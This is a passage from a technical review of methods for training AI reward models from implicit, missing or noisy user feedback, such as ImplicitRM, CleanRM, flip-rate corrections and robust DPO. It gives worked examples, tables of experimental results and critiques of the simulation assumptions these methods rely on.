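An uncopied chat reply therefore counts as 79% of a "yes" and 21% of a "no". Out of 100 replies, the 96 uncopied ones add up to 76 "yes" votes, and the four copied ones bring the total to 80.

To estimate $\hat\ell$ and $\hat t$, ImplicitRM first runs the prompt and answer through a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and takes its internal representation of the last token. Two small neural networks take this representation as input. One estimates preference and later serves as the reward model, and the other estimates propensity.

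Training then repeats two steps. The first uses the networks' current estimates to calculate the group probabilities. The second holds those probabilities fixed and adjusts both networks to match them, using

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\big[w\log\hat\ell + (1-w)\log(1-\hat\ell)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = -\big[v\log\hat t + (1-v)\log(1-\hat t)\big]$$

averaged over all the answers. Here $w$ is the total probability of the two "liked" groups, and $v$ is the total for the two "active" groups. For a copied answer, both are 1. This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for incomplete data that alternates between estimating what is missing and refitting the model.

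Wang and colleagues proved that the preference loss is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would calculate if every user's true preference were visible. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct. ImplicitRM calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of preference and propensity, and the proof doesn't show that training will make these estimates correct.

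### How ImplicitRM performed on simulated users

The experiments used three public datasets with known labels. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings from people, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful an answer is. The researchers split each set of ratings at the median into "liked" and "disliked", then hid some of the labels to imitate users who don't respond. They hid none of the test labels.

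They compared ImplicitRM with the naive approach and 14 other methods, including inverse-propensity weighting and several kinds of positive-unlabelled learning. The main measure was $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that always predicts the average gets 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
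| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the 14 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, though another method, SelectMix, had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers received positive feedback and 0.10 when 90% did. ImplicitRM also outperformed the naive method with five other underlying language models. With the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, its $R^2$ was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the naive method.

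The researchers then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small policies, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether the policies' answers to harmful requests were safe. For the seven-billion-parameter policy, the safety score on HarmBench was 84% with the naive reward model, 91% with the best of the three rivals they tried, and 93% with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the scores were 77%, 84% and 88%. These results suggest that better estimates of preference improve the policy. However, refusals counted as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

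The more serious limitation is in how Wang and colleagues simulated silence. They motivate ImplicitRM by observing that people copy factual answers more often than chat replies. In the simulation, though, the chance of an action depended only on whether the user liked the answer, not on the kind of request. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of receiving positive feedback. Disliked answers had a different chance of an action, but this did not affect which answers received positive feedback, because a disliked answer never counts as positive.

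The experiments gave every liked answer the same propensity, which is the case older methods were designed for. In that case even a naive reward model should rank answers correctly, and much of the gain in $R^2$ could come from correcting the scale of its estimates. When the researchers froze the propensity network, $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22, which they took as evidence that propensities varied between answers. But propensities did not vary between liked answers, so the drop more likely came from freezing the network at a poor value.

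### One copy rate, many explanations

A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Both cases predict 30 copies per 100 answers, so no amount of copy data can distinguish them. The developer can conclude only that between 30% and 100% of users like the answer. For the chat replies, the range is 4% to 100%, so the developer can't tell from the data which kind of answer users prefer.

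ImplicitRM doesn't escape this. Suppose its estimates are 30% for preference and 100% for propensity. It then assigns every uncopied answer to the "disliked, active" group, the updated preference estimate is 30% again, and training stops there. If it starts at 60% and 50%, it stays there too. The same is true of any two estimates whose product is 30%:

$$\underbrace{\hat\ell\hat t}_{\text{copied}} + \underbrace{(1-\hat\ell\hat t)\,\frac{\hat\ell(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat\ell\hat t}}_{\text{uncopied but liked}} = \hat\ell$$

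The result of training therefore depends on the starting estimates. Swapping preference and propensity also only swaps the two losses, so the objective doesn't determine which network should learn which quantity. Suppose a simple version of ImplicitRM keeps a preference estimate and a propensity estimate for factual answers, and another pair for chat replies, all starting at 50%. Because the two estimates in each pair start equal, they stay equal. Both settle at the square root of the copy rate, which is about 55% for factual answers (copy rate 30%) and 20% for chat replies (copy rate 4%). Multiplied together, the estimates in each pair match the copy rate exactly, but the preference estimates wrongly rank factual answers above chat replies.

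In the experiments, this kind of even split would have left the answers in the right order because the propensity was constant, so the simulation couldn't have exposed the problem. Real networks share what they learn across many answers and start from random weights, so they may reach a different solution, but copy records alone don't guarantee that it will be correct.

In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) say that separating preference from propensity is "clearly impossible in general". They prove that it becomes possible if both follow logistic curves, meaning the log-odds of each are a weighted sum of the answer's features. Only one pair of such curves can produce a given pattern of copies, but the data can't show which curve describes preference and which describes propensity. To decide, they assume that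 preference depends more strongly on the features. ImplicitRM's neural networks can fit far more complicated patterns than logistic curves, so this proof doesn't cover them.

Lin and colleagues argue that the part of ReCRec that estimates whether a user saw an item should differ from the part that estimates preference, and should use outside knowledge about exposure. In one version, they pushed the exposure estimates towards each item's popularity, assuming that users are more likely to come across popular items. On three real datasets that included ratings of randomly chosen items, that version beat the best rival by 1.4% to 6.6% on a standard measure of ranking quality. ImplicitRM dropped this difference and gave both networks the same inputs and design.

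### Asking a random few

A developer can look for more evidence in what users do next. Hong and colleagues flagged cases where users complained, repeated themselves or sent a new message too soon to have read the answer properly, and had a language model check them. These cases provide some of the "no" votes that copying can't. But users also differ in how likely they are to give these signals, since some dissatisfied users rephrase their request and others close the app. The researchers also based their threshold for skimming on what users did before clicking dislike, and those users may not behave like everyone else.

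The most direct solution is to choose answers at random and ask the users who received them whether they liked the answer. This means collecting some preference labels from real users, as Chai did with its star ratings. If everyone responds, this gives an unbiased estimate of the share of users who like each kind of answer. With responses from 100 users about factual answers and 100 about chat replies, the estimates would have standard errors of about 5 and 4 percentage points. If the true shares were 80% and 60%, the estimates would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

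The developer can then divide the copy rates by these estimates to find the propensities, 50% and 5%, and use them to correct millions of existing records. This correction assumes the propensity is the same for all answers of one kind. If users copy factual answers with lists more often than equally good answers without them, the reward model will still favour lists. The developer should therefore ask about a wide range of answers, let the estimated propensity depend on features such as length and formatting, and set aside some of the replies to check the result.

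Many users will ignore the question, so the original problem returns in a milder form. Suppose 40% reply and 80% of those say they liked the answer. The true share of users who liked it could be from 32%, if everyone who ignored the question disliked the answer, to 92%, if they all liked it. A small reward for replying or a question that takes one tap to answer might narrow this range.

Even with the right propensities, the correction assumes that everyone who copies an answer liked it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes click by mistake, and Hong and colleagues note that a person may share an answer in order to complain about it. CleanRM is designed to correct such errors in the feedback itself. Some developers limit their use of these signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1, reports that the developers tried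 five signals and kept only two, thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation. They used these two only to select training examples, and they regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

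## When the recorded feedback is wrong: correcting it with a few clean labels

Suppose a developer has a language model read each user's next message and record a "yes" if the user sounds satisfied and a "no" if not. Some of these records will be wrong, because a satisfied user may ask a sharp follow-up question that reads like a complaint, and a dissatisfied one may type "ok, thanks" and leave.

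The two mistakes have separate flip rates. $\mu$ is the probability that the product records a "no" when the user liked the answer, and $\nu$ is the probability that it records a "yes" when the user disliked it. (If the product records silence as a "no", $\mu$ also covers satisfied users who never react, which is the problem ImplicitRM addresses.)

Both rates depend on the request. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an assistant moves a meeting to 2 pm when the user asked for 10 am. Almost anyone would notice, so both rates are low. Someone who asks which team won a tournament can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, so $\nu$ is high. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may complain about honest criticism that they later find useful, so $\mu$ is high.

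### Working backwards from the records

Let $p$ be the share of users who like an answer and $q$ the share of records that are a "yes". With two flip rates, the earlier formula for noisy records becomes

$$q = (1-\mu)\,p + \nu\,(1-p) = \nu + (1-\mu-\nu)\,p$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose 60 out of 100 users like an answer, $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\nu$ is 0.1. The product correctly records a "yes" for 42 of the 60 and wrongly records a "no" for the other 18. It also wrongly records a "yes" for 4 of the 40 users who don't like the answer. The observed "yes" rate is 0.46, so most users seem to dislike the answer. The formula recovers the true rate, $(0.46-0.1)/0.6 = 0.6$.

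*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and estimates the two error rates from a small set of answers that people have also labelled. A developer can do the same for a business signal by having people judge some answers that already have user records. The share of liked answers that have a "no" record estimates $\mu$, and the share of disliked answers that have a "yes" record estimates $\nu$.

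The correction becomes less reliable as the sum of the two rates approaches 1. In every row of this table, 60% of users like the answer.

| $\mu$ | $\nu$ | Observed rate | Standard error of the corrected rate, 1,000 records | Corrected rate if the developer sets $\nu$ too high by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
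| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No estimate | No estimate |

In the last row, the observed rate would be 0.40 whether everyone liked the answer or nobody did, so the records contain no information about how many people liked it.

Correcting with the wrong flip rates can be worse than not correcting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, $1-\mu-\nu$ for one judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler applied the same flip rates to both models, the wrong model came out as more accurate, with high confidence, in a corrected biology comparison. A developer takes the same risk by measuring flip rates on last month's policy and applying them to this month's.

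### Training on corrected records

A reward model learns from individual records, so the correction has to go into the loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the usual yes/no loss when the feedback is a "yes", and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is a "no". The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{yes}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{no}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

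With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, each "yes" record counts as 1.5 "yes" votes and minus 0.5 "no" votes. Each "no" record counts as 1.17 "no" votes and minus 0.17 "yes" votes. The 46 "yes" records and 54 "no" records then add up to 60 "yes" votes and 40 "no" votes, which are the true counts.

Older methods use one pair of flip rates for the whole dataset. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction, which first trains a classifier on the untrusted labels. It estimates the flip rates by comparing that classifier's predictions with the labels in a small trusted set, then uses the rates to train a corrected classifier.

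A global correction can't fix a wrong ranking, because it shifts and stretches every answer's rate in the same way. Suppose 50% of users like a flattering answer and 70% like a blunt one. Some users politely thank the assistant for flattery that didn't help them, so 40% of those who dislike the flattering answer are recorded as liking it ($\nu = 0.4$), while 10% of those who like it are recorded as disliking it ($\mu = 0.1$). Users complain more about bluntness, so the blunt answer has $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$. The observed rates are 65% for the flattering answer and 52% for the blunt one. Correcting both with the average flip rates, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.25$, gives 73% and 49%, which widens the flattering answer's false lead from 13 points to 24. Correcting each answer with its own flip rates recovers the true 50% and 70%.

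### Dropping or down-weighting suspect records

Another approach is to find the wrong records and leave them out. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, so many filters discard examples that the model predicts badly early in training.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, a filter the team developed before CleanRM. SelectiveRM compares each record with the reward model's current predictions for answers of similar meaning and ignores the records that fit worst. A developer who expects 20% of the records to be wrong would keep about 80%.

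This works only if the wrong records differ from most of the others. If most users thank the assistant for flattery that didn't help them, the few honest complaints look like errors and the filter removes them. The researchers accept that the method may work poorly when errors follow a consistent pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reduces this risk by selecting data partly with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

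The same weakness affects attempts to measure noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran an existing error-detection tool on five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of them, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A low figure suggests only that the labels are consistent, and they could still be wrong. A figure near 50% may mean that the tool's model couldn't predict those preferences at all.

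Developers can also give records different weights. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train a reward model, measure its loss on a small trusted set, and calculate how slightly changing each training record's weight would have changed that loss. They then adjust the weights to reduce that loss and repeat the process.

The main dataset was about 155,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The errors in these preference labels are real rather than simulated. On comparisons in science, maths and coding, a reward model trained on the unweighted votes had a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers equal scores. Weighting the votes reduced the loss to 0.557.

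Weighting also made AI labels more useful. When every label counted equally, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes did not improve on the human votes alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone.

### Losses for noisy comparisons

Comparisons need only one flip rate per pair, because the order in which the developer lists the two answers doesn't matter. Much of the work on noisy comparisons builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the score of answer $y$. The score rises as the policy $\pi$ becomes more likely to write $y$ relative to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

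An early variant from 2023, conservative DPO, allows for flips by splitting each vote. If the flip rate is 10%, it counts a label as 90% of a vote for the chosen answer and 10% of a vote for the rejected one. Chowdhury and colleagues showed in 2024 that this leaves a bias, and proposed robust DPO, which subtracts the second part instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - f\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2f}$$

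Here $f$ is the flip rate, $\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r)$ is the DPO loss for preferring the chosen answer, and $\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)$ is the loss for preferring the rejected one. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and the flip rate is 10%, so A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With enough data, ordinary DPO learns a 74% preference for A, conservative DPO learns 69%, and robust DPO learns the correct 80%.

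Robust DPO assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label, and the developer has to know that flip rate or find it by trial and error. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested it on flips that depended on features such as the length of the answers. With 40% of the labels in one dataset flipped, a small model trained with robust DPO picked the better answer 48% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO. The researchers' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair and scored 71%.

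FA-DPO needs no clean labels, but the researchers generated the flipped labels with a simple rule based on the kind of features it uses. When they added no flips and left only the dataset's own errors, its advantage over ordinary DPO was much smaller. It picked the preferred answer 73% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO, but the answers it wrote beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

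Later methods address other kinds of error. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how strongly people prefer an answer. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend against deliberate label flipping by removing or down-weighting the pairs with the greatest influence on training. This defence could matter for business signals, because anyone with an account can click in bad faith.

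A developer can also correct a cheap source without estimating flip rates. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) collect AI labels for many pairs and add human labels for a few. On the small set, they measure how much the training loss changes when AI labels replace human ones, then subtract this difference from the loss on the large set. For example, if AI labels favour concise answers in 68% of the small set and human labels do in 58%, the difference is 10 points, so a figure of 70% on the large set is corrected to 60%.

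This method never divides by $1-\mu-\nu$, so it avoids the instability of the inversion formula. Fiedler found that this type of correction degraded much less as the judge's accuracy fell. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports the largest gains where the synthetic labels differ most from human preferences.

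### How CleanRM estimates the flips

Pan and colleagues released CleanRM in October 2026 for yes/no feedback on single answers. It estimates both flip rates for every answer and works in two stages.

In the first stage, a small neural network takes a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer and predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$. CleanRM puts these into the inversion formula to correct each record. When $\mu$ and $\nu$ are 0.3 and 0.1, a "yes" becomes 1.5 and a "no" becomes −0.17. Neither number means much on its own, but the corrected values of 46 "yes" records and 54 "no" records average 0.6.

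CleanRM then compares the corrected records with the clean labels using *optimal transport*, a method that pairs items from two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a corrected record and a clean label is larger when their values differ and when the two answers differ in meaning, so most records are paired with clean labels for similar answers. Training adjusts the network's flip rates to reduce the total mismatch.

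In the second stage, CleanRM holds the flip rates fixed and trains the reward model on the corrected loss. Pan and colleagues proved that this loss is unbiased if the flip rates are right.

The clean labels may not be enough to determine both flip rates. For a given kind of answer, the clean labels give the true rate $p$ and the user records give the observed rate $q$, which leaves one equation with two unknown flip rates. A true rate of 0.6 and an observed rate of 0.46 fit flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, but also 0.23 and 0. Pan and colleagues prove that CleanRM finds the right flip rates, but only by assuming that corrected records match the clean labels separately for liked and disliked answers. Their experiments could not check this assumption because the answers with clean labels had no noisy records.

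The ambiguity does little harm, because both pairs of flip rates give 0.6 after correction. But it shows that the noisy records help only if flip rates follow simpler patterns than preferences do. If flip rates could vary freely from answer to answer, the correction would only reproduce the average of the nearby clean labels, however many records the developer had.

### Results on three datasets

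Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM, again with the ratings converted to "yes" or "no". They kept 5% of the training labels clean and randomly flipped some of the rest. The table gives $R^2$ on the test labels, which were all clean.

| Method | Uses clean labels? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
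| SelectiveRM (best without clean labels) | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one global flip rate | – | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef (best rival with clean labels) | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, naive training had an $R^2$ below 0, which is the score for always guessing the average. CleanRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but some rivals had a smaller average absolute error on each.

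Replacing the separate flip rates with a single global rate removed much of the gain. That version also forced $\mu$ and $\nu$ to be equal, which could explain some of the drop. But Gold Loss Correction, which allows two different global rates, did no better overall, so the bigger problem seems to be using the same rates for every answer.

Without any clean labels, SelectiveRM achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement over naive training. In this test, the clean labels added a modest amount to what a good filter could do alone. They should matter more when the errors are consistent, because a filter can't detect those.

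The researchers then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies, and had DeepSeek-V4 Flash judge the policies' answers to harmful requests. The scores are the percentage of answers it judged safe.

| Policy | Test | Naive | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7 | 43.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5 | 66.1 | 75.0 |
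| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 52.2 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT | 39.9 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 46.3 | 53.1 | 57.5 |

CleanRM's policies were the safest on every test. But the judge counted refusals as safe, and the researchers didn't measure whether the policies still answered harmless questions well. Training also lasted only 20 steps, too few to show whether a policy would eventually learn to exploit errors in the corrected reward.

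### Simulated errors and real ones

Nobody has yet shown that CleanRM works on real business signals. Pan and colleagues created the errors themselves by training a reward model on the clean data and using its predictions to set each label's chance of flipping. The flip rates therefore depended only on the text of the prompt and answer, in a pattern set by one reward model. CleanRM's estimator is a similar network, so it was well suited to learning that pattern. In a real product, flip rates also depend on things that may not show in the text, such as whether the user is in a hurry or typing on a phone.

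Uneven noise is still a harder test of a correction method than uniform noise, which reward models tolerate fairly well without any correction. Good results under uniform noise are therefore weak evidence that a method works. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a dataset's labels with random ones, which flipped about a quarter of all the labels. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark dropped only moderately, to 0.757, where guessing gives 0.5.

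Real signals can also be far noisier than simulated ones. Pan and colleagues varied the noise only up to an average flip rate of 20%. Suppose half of users like the average message from Meta's chatbot, but only 0.1% of messages get a heart. If the developer records every other message as a "no", $\mu$ is at least 99.8%. The inversion formula then divides by 0.002 or less, which magnifies any error in the observed rate at least 500 times. CleanRM is better suited to signals that most users give one way or the other, such as whether they keep a suggested edit.

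### Would the clean labels be enough alone?

Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with naive training and 20 other methods, but not with a reward model trained only on the clean labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the noisy records contributed.

If the datasets were the same size as in the SelectiveRM experiments, the clean 5% still comes to between about 1,400 and 5,900 labels. The experiments also started from a language model that others had already trained as a reward model, so it may have needed few labels to adapt.

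Related experiments suggest that the answer depends on the number of clean labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier that learned from 500 trusted labels and then labelled a much larger dataset. Policies trained on its labels did better than policies trained directly on a small number of trusted labels, but direct training caught up at between 1,000 and 2,500 trusted labels. CleanRM's clean sets were mostly larger than that, but the two methods differ, so direct training could catch up with CleanRM at a different number.

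In a more useful test, Driss and colleagues took a fixed number of trusted comparisons and used them either for ordinary training, alongside 33,000 Arena votes, or to learn weights for the training data. Splitting them between the two uses was best at every total they tried, with 250 comparisons reserved for learning the weights and the rest used for training. A developer with several thousand clean labels should probably do something similar, rather than use them all to estimate errors.

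### When the clean labels are biased

All these corrections treat the clean labels as the truth, so any bias in them passes into the corrected data. Suppose 60% of users like an assistant's long answers and 60% like its short ones, and the product records a "yes" for 46% of each. The people who provide the clean labels favour length, approving 70% of the long answers but only 50% of the short ones. CleanRM would look for flip rates that turn 46% into 70% for long answers and into 50% for short ones. The original records understated approval equally for both lengths, but the corrected records would make long answers look more popular than short ones.

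CleanRM's tests couldn't have revealed this problem, because the clean labels and the test labels came from the same source. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, a high $R^2$ means that CleanRM's predictions closely matched GPT-4's ratings, including any bias toward polished style. If the clean labels and the test labels share a bias, CleanRM scores higher by reproducing it.

The clean labels also determine which disagreements count as errors. To illustrate noise, Pan and colleagues describe two good replies to someone who needs support, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They stipulate that practical help is the true preference, so a vote for reassurance counts as a flip. But the voter may have wanted reassurance. With enough clean labels from people who prefer practical help, CleanRM would learn to "correct" that vote, and the reward model would lose accurate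 information about what some users want.

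## What each source shows about what users value

Users know things that a paid annotator has to guess. They know whether they want practical help or reassurance when they ask for support, whether an outline will become a school essay or a wedding speech, and what facts about themselves they left out of the request. They also often find out whether the answer worked. A programmer who runs the suggested code sees within seconds if it crashes, while an annotator who only reads it may miss the bug.

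Users reveal some of this knowledge in conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example of a user who looks at a chart and asks the assistant to label the y-axis. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Such feedback is far more common than hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

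A user's feedback may reflect needs that other users don't share. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that would improve the answer for other people with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. The personal complaints could help an assistant adapt to one user, but a developer who trained a model on all the complaints might teach it to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

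### Does feedback from conversations improve models?

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether a model can learn from what users complain about. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one when given the complaint and one when given only the original request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of replacements. The same model wrote both sets for the same requests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the complaints.

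The researchers scored the trained models on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple two-part questions. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, and they used 500 of these. The conversations came from LMSYS, a site where people try out and compare models, and WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs.

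| Model | Conversations | MT-Bench without complaints | MT-Bench with complaints | WildBench without complaints | WildBench with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna | WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral | WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. It lowered the WildBench score in every comparison. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

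The vegan pasta example shows how that could happen. Training paired the original request with an answer that took account of the later complaint, so the model learned to add details that weren't in the request. The researchers did not separate personal complaints from general ones. They also used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

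Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is good but the evaluation is flawed. They removed the personal complaints, then asked models to revise the original answers with or without the remaining feedback. An AI judge checked whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. On real conversations, seeing the feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

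The researchers then showed the judge both revisions without the feedback and asked which was better. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written it and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. It seemed to favor polish over substance. If so, benchmarks scored by language models could miss real improvements, including some in Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiment. Their data fits this. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model given the complaint preferred the replacement written using it 48% of the time. Given only the original request, the reward model preferred that replacement 19% of the time.

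The rise from 70% to 89% needs some caution, though. The check measured whether a revision followed the feedback, which gave an advantage to a model that had read the feedback. The check was also unreliable on real conversations, where it agreed only weakly with human labels on 63 cases (kappa 0.24). The 34% and 54% figures depend on the same check, which was used to determine which revisions had fixed the issue.

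Don-Yehiya and colleagues have firmer results from errors they planted themselves. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command that should delete only inactive accounts, so it deletes every account. The kappa on planted errors was 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of errors corrected from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 49% to 81% for Qwen. Saying only that the answer was wrong still helped, by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, so even a thumbs down can be useful to a model that can find and fix the error itself. But the feedback came from a language model that knew exactly where each error was, and real users often won't know that.

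The planted errors also suggest that users can supply information that AI labels can't, because an AI judge is less reliable on the problems where a developer most needs user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, one that fixed the error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it had been able to fix without help, but 72% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

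The two papers are compatible because a complaint can help a model fix the answer that prompted it without making the model better for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Liu, Zhang and Choi's training without personal complaints and have people who know what the users wanted judge the results.

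### Mouse movements and gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's scrolling, mouse movements and gaze reveal which of two answers they prefer, even if they don't say. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to ask language models about topics from Wikipedia. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the position of the mouse and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The workers also said which answer they preferred, which gave 695 comparisons.

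Reward models that used only the text predicted about 55% of workers' choices between answers, hardly better than guessing. The answers came from capable models and the workers didn't know the topics well, so few errors were obvious to them. Adding data on how the workers read the answers raised the accuracy to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it.

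The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Before that selection, accuracy was 60.7%.

Mouse data contributed more to accuracy than gaze data did. Accuracy was 62.7% without the gaze data and 60.9% without the mouse data. This helps developers because any website can record mouse movements, while few users would agree to a webcam. Mouse data was most informative on long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll.

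The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small models, and an AI judge scored the models' answers out of 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Predictions that used both were more accurate but raised it by only 0.19, and the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11. The researchers think noise in the gaze data did some harm, and that the predictions had an advantage over the actual choices because each came with a confidence level that the training could use. Better knowledge of what the workers preferred can't by itself explain the gain of 0.35.

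These were paid workers who had to read two answers to compare them. An ordinary user gets one answer, and may scroll straight to the line they need or leave the mouse still while doing something else. Chang and colleagues did run a smaller test with one answer at a time, in which workers said whether they preferred it to the previous one. Across 248 comparisons, data on how they read raised accuracy from 52% to 63%. The method also can't score an answer that nobody has read, so the developer needs new reactions from users at every round of training. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

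Even a perfect version would only predict which answer someone says they prefer just after reading it. They may think differently the next day.

### Behaviour, approval and considered preference

Suppose someone asks an assistant to write a reply to their partner after a quarrel. They copy the draft and send it, which is behaviour, and type "perfect", which is approval in the moment. The next morning they reread the message, find that it sounds nothing like them, and wish the assistant had helped them work out what they wanted to say. That wish reflects their *considered preference*, which is what they would endorse on reflection. A product that recorded copies and praise would count two successes for this answer.

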